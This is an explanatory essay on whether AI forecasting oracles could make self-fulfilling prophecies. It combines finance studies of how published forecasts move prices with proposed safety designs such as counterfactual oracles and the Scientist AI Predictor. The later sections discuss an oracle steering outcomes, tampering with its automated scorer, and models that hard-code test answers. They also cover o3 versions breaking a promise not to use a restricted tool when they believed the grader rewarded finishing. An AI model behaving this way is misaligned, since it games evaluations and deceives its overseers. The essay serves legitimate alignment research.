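Levmore expects the oracle's forecasts to stop negating themselves as investors gain experience with them. Once investors have seen what follows a gloomy forecast, they will race to sell and then to buy back, and prices should settle at a level where both the oracle and the market are right. He doesn't extend this to a politician who warns of a disaster, because disasters are too rare for anyone to learn the pattern.

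Shares that join the S&P 500 offer a test of such learning, because funds that track the index have to buy them whatever their prospects. Greenwood and Sammon (2022), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that shares joining the index had an average abnormal return of 3.4% in the 1980s and 7.6% in the 1990s. The figure fell to 5.2% in the 2000s and 0.8% in the 2010s, although the amount of money tracking the index kept growing. Investment banks had hired specialists in index trading, and other institutions were ready to sell to the funds. The published version (2025) reports a similar decline in other families of indices.

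Learning was only one cause of the decline. More than 80% of new members now move up from an index of mid-sized companies, compared with about 40% in the 1990s, and funds that track the smaller index sell the shares as funds that track the larger one buy them. The adjustment was also slow, as the effect more than doubled after economists described it in 1986 before it shrank. Traders also knew that the funds were buying automatically, whereas an oracle's readers wouldn't know which of its forecasts were unfounded. If most were sound, readers would lose money by discounting them all.

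To decide how far to discount an oracle's forecasts, investors need to know how skilled it is. They can't judge this from its public record, because a forecast may have come true by influencing the outcome. Levmore therefore suggests testing a prophet in a "black box", where it makes many forecasts that nobody hears until the outcomes are known. The testers must also make sure that the prophet hasn't given different forecasts to different audiences so that some are bound to come true. Such a test would measure skill fairly, but like a training record on past events, it couldn't rule out that the oracle would steer outcomes once its forecasts were public.

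### What publication does to a profitable pattern

Finance researchers have published many forecasts that tend to become less accurate when traders act on them. When a paper reports that one type of share earns higher returns than another, it gives traders a reason to buy the first type and sell the second. If enough of them do, prices adjust and the difference in returns shrinks.

In the main study of this effect, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors of share returns from 80 academic studies. For most predictors, they calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They compared these returns across three periods.

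| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

Returns fell by 26% in the second period and by 58% in the third, both relative to each predictor's own earlier record. Most investors hadn't yet heard of the predictor in the second period, so much of that fall probably reflects patterns that were partly flukes in the original data. Some traders may have acted on early drafts, so flukes can account for a fall of at most 26%. The rest of the fall by the third period, at least 32% of the original return, would then be due to publication.

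A general fall in trading costs doesn't account for the result. When McLean and Pontiff removed any change that affected all the predictors in the same month, returns were still 53% lower after publication. They also found that trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, as did short selling of those with poor predicted returns. Returns held up best among shares that are costly to arbitrage, namely thinly traded shares and those with large price swings unrelated to their industry.

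This is good evidence that capital moves towards a published opportunity, but slowly. In the first two years after publication, returns were about the same as just before it, and they fell further only in the third year. These yearly estimates are less certain because they split the data finely. On average, 42% of the original return remained after publication.

The study is also weaker evidence about false forecasts than about true ones. If the original patterns were pricing mistakes, the papers gave traders information that helped correct them. An unfounded forecast would create a mistake, and other traders would have to notice it without a paper pointing it out.

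### Limits on skill and persuasion

Other limits on forecasts could apply outside markets as well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits anyone's accuracy, and that people are already close to that limit. They add that it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

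They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They give little weight to experiments in which participants lose nothing by being persuaded, or lose only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. In an interview with the digital rights group EFF, Narayanan also doubted that any piece of text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. The pair's later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Competing traders and sceptical readers would be such limits.

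The forecasting prediction already looks doubtful. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that AI systems are beating prediction markets, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that evidence is overturning both predictions. Even if both held, they would do little to rule out self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle can have influence if it forecasts well enough for readers to trust it, even if it doesn't outperform the best people. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone to act against their interests, because acting on a forecast can be each investor's best choice when others are doing the same.

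Arbitrage gives no protection when the forecast changes the value being forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a company that would have earned 6 earns 10.5 once the oracle has forecast 10.5. A trader who correctly worked out the original figure and bet that the share price would fall to match it would lose money. The same is true whenever belief creates or destroys value, as in a bank run. Even a trader with plenty of capital and patience would gain nothing by waiting, because nothing would push the price back to its old level.

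## The view that training, not influence, decides the risk

If a forecast can change the value it describes, traders may have no reason to correct it, and any protection has to come from elsewhere. One proposal is to rely on the oracle's training. If training never rewarded a forecast for its effects, the oracle's answers might still move prices a great deal, but the oracle would have no incentive to cause one price change rather than another.

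### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this idea into a design, the counterfactual oracle, which earns its score only from forecasts that nobody reads. It handles each question in four steps:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces its forecast. A random draw, which the oracle cannot predict, then decides what happens to that forecast.
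3. With a small probability, say 1%, the draw triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever sees the forecast. An automated system waits for the company's results and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does the user see the forecast.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

0.01 × (average score when nobody reads the forecast)

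The factor of 0.01 shrinks the reward but doesn't change which forecast earns the most. After an erasure the forecast can't affect the profit, so under a proper scoring rule the oracle does best by honestly reporting the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. A forecast that would ruin the company, or persuade readers to release the oracle from confinement, earns nothing extra, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads the forecast.

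The order of the steps matters because an oracle that knew in advance which forecasts people would read could give honest answers to the machine and different ones to its readers. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) explains the design as ordinary machine learning on a random sample of live questions, and quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on why the sample must be random. If the system can't tell which questions will become training data, good behaviour on the training questions has to carry over to the rest.

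Erasure also keeps the oracle up to date. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes how developers usually collect data, train a system and deploy it, after which the data become less relevant as the world changes. Erased forecasts provide fresh data that the oracle hasn't influenced.

### A forecast of a world without the forecast

The drawback of this safety is that the oracle answers a slightly different question from the one its readers care about. In the profit simulation, the company earns 6 if no forecast is published, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if one is. A counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast leads to a profit of 7.8.

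Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25. Its error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. Publishing a correct forecast of the undisturbed profit raises the actual profit by 30%, so the company that would have earned 25 earns 32.5. Across all 26 companies, the mean squared error on published forecasts would still be about 19 even if the network had learned the undisturbed profits perfectly. More training wouldn't help, because the network never receives feedback on published forecasts. If the undisturbed outcome were already a fixed point, there would be no error, however strongly people responded.

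Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating forecasts, which lead them to prevent the predicted harm. For example, a counterfactual oracle would report the flood damage to expect if nobody prepared, and its readers would then build a barrier that makes the forecast wrong. An oracle that had to be right after publication could report only the damage that remained once people had reacted to the forecast, which might make the barrier look unnecessary.

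The design also limits what users can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, without seeing the forecast. If 1% of forecasts are erased, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored forecasts.

Holtman proposes a version in which users see every answer. The oracle builds a model of a world in which its users always see a blank screen, works out which answer would be most accurate there, and displays that answer in the real world. But if the screen is never blank in reality, the oracle has no direct record of what people do when they see a blank one. Holtman suggests that the oracle learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which gave them no more relevant information than a blank screen would have.

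Real erasures can also be used to measure the effect of publication. Because forecasts are erased at random, published and erased forecasts concern the same kinds of company on average, so the difference between their outcomes measures that effect. Event studies can't provide this comparison, although it still wouldn't separate the effect of information from that of influence.

### The Scientist AI Predictor

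Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested having it predict a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This has the same drawback as erasure. They also suggested using a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which would withhold an answer if publishing it would, for example, influence an election.

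The formal 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues handles published forecasts differently. In its design, the central component, called the Predictor, estimates how each possible forecast would affect the world. A separate program then selects which forecast to publish.

Developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset. Each record is either a direct observation, such as a measurement, or a note that someone made a claim. A statement by the Flat Earth Society counts as evidence of what the Society says, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from some broad starting assumptions and the dataset. Every question therefore has one right answer, and nothing that happens after publication changes it.

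Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its published answers. They may record what happened after publication, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. This rule is hard to keep because, if customers abandon predictors with poor public records, their choices produce the selection that developers must avoid.

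The 2026 paper expresses this neutrality as a symmetry. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the published forecast gives an upward step a chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 without being wrong by forecasting 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

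The symmetry condition forbids this, because positions to the left and right of zero are mirror images. A predictor that gives a 75% chance of an upward step at 5 must give a 75% chance of a downward step at −5, which moves the number away from 10. But the condition allows a predictor to pull the number towards zero from both sides, since zero is its own mirror image. How much protection the condition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open, and some events, such as a bank run, have no obvious mirror image.

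### How the outer program chooses a forecast

The Predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, meaning an action that changes the future, and not as evidence about the past. For example, if it treated a published 90% forecast of a bank run as evidence, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble, since careful forecasters don't publish such numbers about healthy banks. Because it treats the forecast as an intervention, it leaves its estimate of the bank's finances unchanged and predicts only how depositors will react.

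The outer program can therefore query the Predictor for the probability that would result from publishing any given number. It looks for a fixed point, which is a number that equals the probability that would result from publishing it. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If there are none, it can publish the number closest to the probability that would result. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a program that counted a run as a harm would publish 10%.

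The earlier default example shows how the designs differ. After a forecast of p, the probability that the company defaults is 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose that without a forecast it would be 0.4.

| How the forecast is chosen | Published forecast | Probability of default afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | none | 40% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 50% |
| Outer program that publishes the fixed point | 60% | 60% |
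| Oracle that maximises its score on published forecasts | 100% | 80% |

Neither the counterfactual oracle nor the outer program has an incentive to cause the default, but both make it more likely. The outer program gives the accurate forecast and does more damage than the counterfactual oracle. Removing the incentive to steer prevents the worst result in the table, but the forecasts still influence the outcome.

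The guardrail therefore has to limit the damage. It withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise in probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. If the developers had listed default as a harm and set the limit at 0.7, the guardrail would withhold the 60% forecast, because publishing it would raise the log-odds of default by about 0.8.

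### What the safety bound says

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, which means one whose answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors were sorted into groups with about the same training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

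The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument rests on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The true share could be far larger, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated reassurance as always harmless might make all 10,000 errors.

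Their case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. A search could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't show that R is small.

The argument has other conditions. The theorem measures harm by the posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. Even with perfect probabilities, the guardrail has to be adequate over a series of answers, because many small increases in risk could add up. The guarantee covers one Predictor at a time and excludes deliberate misuse.

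The argument has a more basic limit when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues apply it only to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but one accurate forecast can be enough to start a bank run. Protection against such a forecast comes from the guardrail and the outer program, and therefore from the people who write their rules.

### Oracles that learn from one another

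Erasing one oracle's forecast doesn't help much if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world where people had read the second one's answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post points out that the same problem could arise even if everyone followed this rule, if several groups each built a counterfactual oracle and published its answers.

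The profit simulation shows how badly this could go. Suppose two firms run counterfactual oracles, each with its own 1% chance of erasure, and investors respond to the average of the forecasts they can see. When one firm's oracle undergoes an erasure, investors can almost always still read the other's forecast. Each oracle therefore learns to predict the profit that follows its rival's forecast:

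x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

With one competitor, the solution is 10.39. A single counterfactual oracle would forecast 6, and an oracle trained by ordinary methods on its published forecasts would reach 10.5. The competitor therefore removes nearly all the benefit of erasure, even though neither oracle gains anything by influencing its own score.

Both firms can fix this by using the same random draw, so that they withhold their forecasts together and each oracle learns to answer 6. This is technically simple, but it requires rival firms to cooperate and to leave their customers without answers at the same moment. The shared draw would also have to include every other influential forecaster, human or machine.

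### Prophecies without a motive

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a predictor could make a self-fulfilling forecast without any incentive to do so. The predictor might forecast by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is plausible. Suppose the story includes a minister who consults a famous forecasting system and acts on the answer. The only information the predictor has about how that system works is that its predictions always seem to come true.

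In the first draft, the system forecasts a shortage, the minister orders extra supplies, and no shortage occurs. This is implausible for a system that is never wrong, so the predictor changes the forecast in the story. The minister then acts differently, which changes the outcome again. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast and the outcome agree. The famous system might be the predictor itself, but the predictor doesn't need to know that. In the discussion below the post, its author concedes that the revisions are not certain to reach a fixed point, because repairing one part of the story may spoil another.

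As a remedy, the post suggests asking what would happen if people ignored every such system, present or future. The answer would be free of self-fulfilling prophecies, but it would describe a world that becomes less like the real one as more people rely on AI forecasts. The 2026 paper instead makes the search for fixed points explicit by having the outer program do it.

A related objection is that an oracle could discover self-fulfilling prophecies by reasoning alone. Any system that has learned economics will have learned about bank runs, even if none of its training forecasts caused one. The Predictor needs this knowledge because the outer program has to query it about the effects of each forecast. A counterfactual oracle that knows how to start a run still has no reason to start one, as long as its only goal is its score on the current question after an erasure.

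It is uncertain whether training would produce such an oracle, and Wei Dai lists this among the design's unsolved problems. The discussion of the post gives an example of training that would fail, in which the developers keep the model after each question if it did well and randomise all its settings if it did badly. In the long run, the models that survive are those that do well on every later question, and one way to do that is to use today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier. Gradient training is less prone to this because each update improves the answer to the current question, which should remove any tendency to sacrifice that answer for later gains. But one participant thinks that systems with longer-term aims might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. The discussion includes no experiments that test these claims.

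The automated scorer is another weak point. An oracle that tries to forecast accurately behaves the same as one that tries to make the scorer record a high mark, until tampering becomes possible. Wei Dai adds that an oracle might expect a hostile government or another AI to take control of its scoring, and shape its answers to please that future controller. For these reasons, Wei Dai finds it misleading to call the design safe.

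### Who chooses the fixed point

Even if all this worked, somebody would still have to decide which fixed point to publish. With a bank run, nearly everyone would choose the calm outcome. But the share in the earlier example would settle around $40 or $60, whichever the oracle announced. Current shareholders want $60, and people who plan to buy want $40. The goal of avoiding harm doesn't favor either price, so whoever writes the outer program's rules decides which group gains.

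Bengio and colleagues reply that the choice is at least explicit. If an oracle revised its forecasts until they came true, nobody could inspect the reason for the choice. The researchers accept that defining harm is a very difficult ethical question that their theorem doesn't answer.

Withholding a forecast can also influence events, although the guardrail is based on the assumption that it is the cautious option. If an oracle published a default forecast for every large company each month, then left one company out one month, lenders could take the omission as a warning. A counterfactual oracle avoids choosing between fixed points, but its operators still influence events when they decide which questions to ask and whose forecasts to publish.

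### Whether current training creates a stake in scores

The case for safe training assumes that developers know what their training rewards and that the finished system has no other aims. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. However, this behaviour might be a collection of narrow tricks rather than a general interest in scores.

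In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a test for a general interest in reward. They trained two copies of a language model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the automated grader prefers one style of code while users or developers prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used the style it associated with the grader 80% of the time and the second copy used that same style 30% of the time, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model indifferent to the grader would show no gap in the grader's favour. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a model that read them in a prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

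They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results of an honesty test in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

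| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to favour a known party, and on short programming tasks the largest gaps appeared where expected. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model a stake in its scores. The evidence about products is more limited, because o3 is an older model, these versions had no safety training, and the effect varied between tasks, none of which involved forecasting.

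The result doesn't apply directly to the Scientist AI Predictor, whose designers rule out reinforcement learning based on consequences and don't plan to start from an existing language model. It matters more for an oracle that developers build by adapting a current model. Even if they train it carefully to forecast, the model may already have learned to pursue high scores during earlier training on other tasks.

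The counterfactual oracle design relies on the oracle trying to score well, since it answers honestly in order to do well after an erasure. That aim would not in itself make the oracle dangerous. But the models in these experiments acted on false beliefs about the grader that the researchers had given them. An adapted oracle might read news articles that rank AI forecasters by their public records and conclude that its published forecasts count toward its score. In the default example, the best forecast under that belief is 100%, even if its developers have never scored a published answer. Researchers could use the same method to test for this, by teaching one copy of a forecaster that only unread forecasts earn a score and another that published ones do, then comparing their predictions.

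## How far analyst recommendations move share prices

Even a forecaster with no stake in its score can move prices if people act on its forecasts. The longest record of such effects comes from sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and publish reports on companies' shares. A typical report gives a rating from strong buy to strong sell, an earnings forecast, and a price target, which is the share price the analyst expects within 12 months.

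### The first three days and the months after

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major American brokerage firms. Asquith, Mikhail and Au (2003), in *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports*, report the average returns he found for the three days around the announcement, adjusted for company size.

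| Change in rating | Three-day return |
|---|---|
| Added to the strong buy list | 2.98% |
| Removed from the strong buy list | −1.94% |
| Added to the strong sell list | −4.69% |
| Removed from the strong sell list | 0.32% |

Share prices react most to new sell ratings, probably because analysts so rarely issue them. Only 0.5% of the 1,126 reports that Asquith and colleagues read carried a sell or strong sell rating. Analysts depend on company managers for information, and their employers want the company's banking business. A sell rating puts both at risk, so readers can take it as a sign of conviction. An oracle that risks nothing similar when it makes gloomy forecasts would not gain credibility this way.

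Few of the recommendations coincided with new public news or contained facts that investors couldn't already get, so investors were reacting mostly to an analyst's judgement of known facts. The reaction could be an information effect, since a careful reading of public accounts can reveal something that others have missed. It could also be an influence effect, if investors bought because a well-known firm told them to.

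Later price movements partly test whether the analysts had real information or investors merely followed them. After the first reaction, prices kept moving in the same direction, rising a further 2.4% over a short period after buy recommendations and falling a further 9.1% over six months after sell recommendations. If the recommendations had contained no information, prices should have drifted back once the excitement passed. Womack concluded that the first reaction had been incomplete, which suggests that the analysts knew something. But investors who followed the recommendations late could also have caused the drift, and returns over six months are much harder to measure than returns over three days.

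The drift has since faded. A digest by the CFA Institute (2016), a professional body for investment managers, describes a study that found the average drift between 2003 and 2010 was no longer persistently different from zero. The researchers suggested this was because trading had become cheaper and arbitrageurs more active. They also found no evidence that analysts were better informed about the shares' prospects.

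A drift of zero could mean that the price absorbed real information at once, or that it moved for no good reason and stayed there. A small reversal could also be hidden by the noise in prices over so long a period.

### How often a recommendation visibly moves a share

An average of 2% or 3% could come from many small reactions or a few large ones. Loh and Stulz, whose two-day averages for downgrades are cited earlier, tried to find out which. The 2009 version of their paper uses a three-day window and starts with 196,854 recommendations from 1993 to 2006, including some that repeated the analyst's earlier rating.

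The study counted a rating change as influential if the abnormal return exceeded 1.96 times the share's usual three-day noise. Once dates with earnings reports, company guidance or several recommendations were excluded, about 10% of the changes met this threshold. The figure is 12% in the published version, which uses a two-day window. More than a third of the reactions went the wrong way, with the share rising after a downgrade or falling after an upgrade.

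The test is too demanding to show that most recommendations do nothing. A share with daily noise of 2% has to move 6.8% in three days to pass. Suppose that every downgrade lowered the share price by exactly 1.6%, about the average Loh and Stulz found for one-step downgrades after removing company news. With normally distributed noise of 2% a day, the price would still rise in 32% of cases, and only about 7% of downgrades would count as influential. Noise could therefore account for nearly all the cases in which prices moved in the wrong direction, even if every downgrade had an effect.

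The effects vary in size. For one-step downgrades without company news, the mean return was −1.62% but the median was −1.07%, so a minority of large falls pulls the average down. The sample ends before one well-known example, on August 15, 2007, when shares in the mortgage lender Countrywide fell 13% after an analyst at Merrill Lynch questioned whether it could cope with the credit crunch.

Large moves also happen without any recommendation. *Are analysts' recommendations informative?* (Bradley, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) applied a similar test to 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2007. It found unusually large returns in 14.2% of the two-day windows around recommendations that didn't overlap with company news, but also in 7.6% of all two-day windows. Roughly half of the large returns around recommendations might therefore have occurred anyway.

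Shorter windows separate the two much better. Bradley and colleagues divided the trading day into 15-minute intervals and found sudden price jumps in 0.44% of all intervals, but in 25% of those with a recommendation and no other company news. The corresponding figures were 16% for earnings announcements and 10% for companies' own guidance about future results. A recommendation was more likely to make the price jump than the company's own figures, perhaps because investors already had a good idea of what the company would report.

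### Which analysts and which companies

Some analysts have much more effect than others. Loh and Stulz found that a recommendation change was more likely to be influential if it came from an analyst whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked as a star, or whose past rating changes other analysts had quickly followed. Influence was also more likely if the analyst had covered the company for longer than rivals had, or published an earnings forecast at the same time. Influential changes also moved away from the average rating of other analysts more often than other changes did, at about 58% compared with 53%.

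Analysts who forecast earnings more accurately were also more likely to make influential recommendation changes, but the raw difference in accuracy was tiny. On a five-step scale, the average accuracy rank was 2.80 for influential changes and 2.77 for the others. The two groups differed more in the analysts' reputation and record of being followed.

About a quarter of analysts with at least five rating changes never made an influential one. Loh and Stulz take this as a sign that only some analysts can move prices, but chance could explain much of it. If every change had a 10% chance of being influential, an analyst who made 13 changes would still have a one in four chance of never making an influential one. The comparison of individual recommendations is better evidence that analysts differ, because it doesn't depend on how many each analyst made.

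Reactions were also more often visible for small companies, fast-growing companies, and companies owned largely by institutions such as pension funds, which are the main readers of analysts' reports. They were less often visible when many analysts covered the company. Another opinion adds little when there are already many, which suggests that an oracle would most affect the share prices of companies that few other forecasters follow.

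Analysts' recommendations became more likely to be influential after two reforms. In 2000, American regulators stopped companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before the public, and in 2003, large banks agreed to a settlement over conflicts of interest in their research. The increase hints that analysts had not moved prices mainly by passing on private tips, because the first reform should have reduced their influence if they had. Investors may have trusted analysts more once the conflicts were smaller, or analysts may have worked harder on their own research.

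In the three months after an influential recommendation, other analysts revised their earnings forecasts by larger amounts, and trading and price swings increased. Loh and Stulz describe this as a change of paradigm, in which investors drop one simple view of a company and adopt another. The other analysts may have been following the first, or they may have been responding to the same facts a little later.

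### Whether analysts follow the news

Altınkılıç and Hansen (2009) argued in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions* that analysts change their ratings just after prices have moved for other reasons, which would make all these reactions misleading. Analysts typically downgrade after bad news and upgrade after good news, so a return measured over whole days includes the reaction to the news itself.

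Altınkılıç and Hansen found that in the 30 minutes around the announcement of a revised recommendation, shares rose by an average of 0.03% for upgrades and fell by an average of 0.03% for downgrades. Most of the price change had come earlier. They concluded that the revisions usually contain no information for investors. *Are Analysts' Forecasts Informative to the General Public?* (2013) reached a similar conclusion about revisions of earnings forecasts.

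If they were right, the finding would be even more reassuring about the influence of forecasts than about the information in them, because a price that doesn't move when a forecast appears is responding neither to the forecast's facts nor to its author's reputation.

Both sides relied on I/B/E/S, a commercial database that records when brokers issue forecasts, and Bradley and colleagues suspected that the recorded times were late. If a broker published a downgrade at 8:30 in the morning and the database listed it at 10:30, researchers looking at the 30 minutes around the recorded time would miss the reaction, and the earlier fall in the share price would look like a response to other news.

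Researchers searched newswires for each of 3,993 recommendations that a database listed during trading hours. They found about 14% of them, and in 56% of those cases the newswire had carried the recommendation before the time listed in the database. This gave them corrected times for 305 recommendations. The database was late by an average of 2.4 hours, and most of the 305 had come out before the market opened.

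| Time used for the same 305 recommendations | Upgrades | Downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Database time | −0.07% | −0.09% |
| Newswire time | 1.83% | −2.10% |

The correction raises the measured price move from almost nothing to about 2%, which is strong evidence that late time stamps produced the earlier result. The exact figures are less reliable. Newswires probably report recommendations that their editors expect to matter, so the 305 recommendations may have had unusually large effects. When a recommendation came out before the market opened, the researchers could only compare the opening price with the previous day's close, so the measured move could include the effect of other overnight news.

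They did check the recommendations they couldn't find on the newswires. If many of these had come out before the market opened, prices should have moved overnight, before the time recorded in the database. Prices moved overnight by an average of 0.82% for upgrades and −0.84% for downgrades. This is less than half the move for the corrected group, though the average would be lower if some of the recorded times were right.

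Another way to test whether analysts follow the news is to compare each revision with the company announcement before it. According to Rice University's business school, a 2015 study by Li, Ramesh and co-authors did this and found that only 28% of revisions agreed with the news. In the remaining cases, analysts contradicted the news or acted independently of it. So repeating the news can't explain most revisions, although the school adds that the analysts weren't necessarily right.

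The dispute was about timing, and Bradley and colleagues have the better case. Prices do move when the recommendation appears. But their result doesn't show whether investors were responding to better analysis or to the analyst's name.

### From a price reaction to a response slope

A rating is a poor measure of how much a forecast has changed, because "buy" could mean an expected gain of 10% or 50%. A price target is a number, so researchers can compare the size of a revision with how far the share price moves in response.

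Asquith and colleagues studied reports from 1997 to 1999 by 56 leading analysts at 11 investment banks. They read each report in full, recorded its contents by hand, and compared the percentage change in its target price with the share's market-adjusted return over the five days centred on the report. A 10% increase in the target went with a 3.2% rise in the share price. The rise was 2.1% after controlling for the rating, the earnings forecast, the bank's ties to the company and the arguments in the report.

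Brav and Lehavy (2003), in *An Empirical Analysis of Analysts' Target Prices*, found that share prices reacted significantly to target revisions in a much larger dataset from the same years, even after allowing for ratings and earnings forecasts. The evidence for the effect therefore doesn't come only from one small sample.

These percentages differ slightly from a response slope because the target and the price start at different levels. Suppose a share trades at $50 and the analyst raises the target by 10%, from $65 to $71.50. By the estimate with all the controls, the price rises by 2.1%, or about $1.05. The forecast has gone up by $6.50, so each extra dollar in the forecast adds about 16 cents (1.05/6.50) to the price, a response slope of 0.16.

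In general, the slope is the percentage reaction per 1% revision, multiplied by the ratio of the price to the old target. The right-hand column below gives the slope for a target 30% above the price, which is roughly typical of the reports in the study. The last three rows come from a separate calculation that excludes reports within four days of other company news.

| Reports | Price change per 1% change in target | Response slope |
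|---|---|---|
| All, target revision alone | 0.32% | 0.25 |
| All, with controls | 0.21% | 0.16 |
| Downgrades | 0.51% | 0.39 |
| Reiterations of the same rating | 0.12% | 0.09 |
| Upgrades | −0.03% (no clear effect) | −0.02 |

If the five-day move lasts until the date of the target, as the conversion assumes, a slope of 0.16 means that when an analyst raises a target by $10, the reaction accounts for $1.60 of the increase. The other $8.40 has to come from the company's prospects or from elsewhere in the market, or the forecast will be too high. The slope is well below the 0.6 that Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed in their simulation, although their slope was for profits.

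Shares of upgraded companies rose by 4.5% on average, and investors seem to have reacted to the upgrade itself, whatever the new target price. A straight line fits this response badly because most of it comes in one step, when the rating changes, and a higher target adds nothing.

Reiterations are the closest match in these data to an oracle that gives only a number, because the target changes while the rating stays the same. Their slope is about 0.09. The downgrade slope is four times as large, but it is based on few cases. The full sample had only 125 downgrades, of which 82 had a target, and excluding cases with other news left even fewer.

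A recommendation without a target can be converted more crudely. If we treat the upgrade as a forecast of a 20% gain, where readers had expected none, the reaction of about 2% that Bradley and colleagues found gives a slope of 0.1 (2 divided by 20). If the facts behind the upgrade were favourable, they account for some of the 2%, so the slope for influence alone must be below 0.1. That makes 0.1 an upper bound for this case only, and it would fail if followers kept buying after the window closed or if the upgrade raised readers' forecast by less than 20 points.

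The slopes from price targets also include the effect of information, and they are biased upward for another reason. The five-day window starts two days before the report, so it includes some cases in which the share rose first and the analyst raised the target in response. The analysts were also among the best known in the country, and the study covered the dot-com boom, when targets received a lot of publicity, so the slopes may be higher than usual. Reactions to target revisions were smaller for larger companies, which would make these slopes too high for a forecast about, say, Apple. However, Asquith and colleagues may have missed some intermediate reports and so measured some revisions from an outdated target, which would weaken the relationship they found.

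### How much of the slope is influence

Asquith and colleagues counted the positive and negative arguments in each analyst report, on subjects such as revenue, management and competition. Each extra positive argument, net of negative ones, was associated with a further price rise of about 1%. Investors were therefore responding to the stated reasons as well as the forecast number. But the count doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, and a fluent argument with nothing new in it might also persuade investors.

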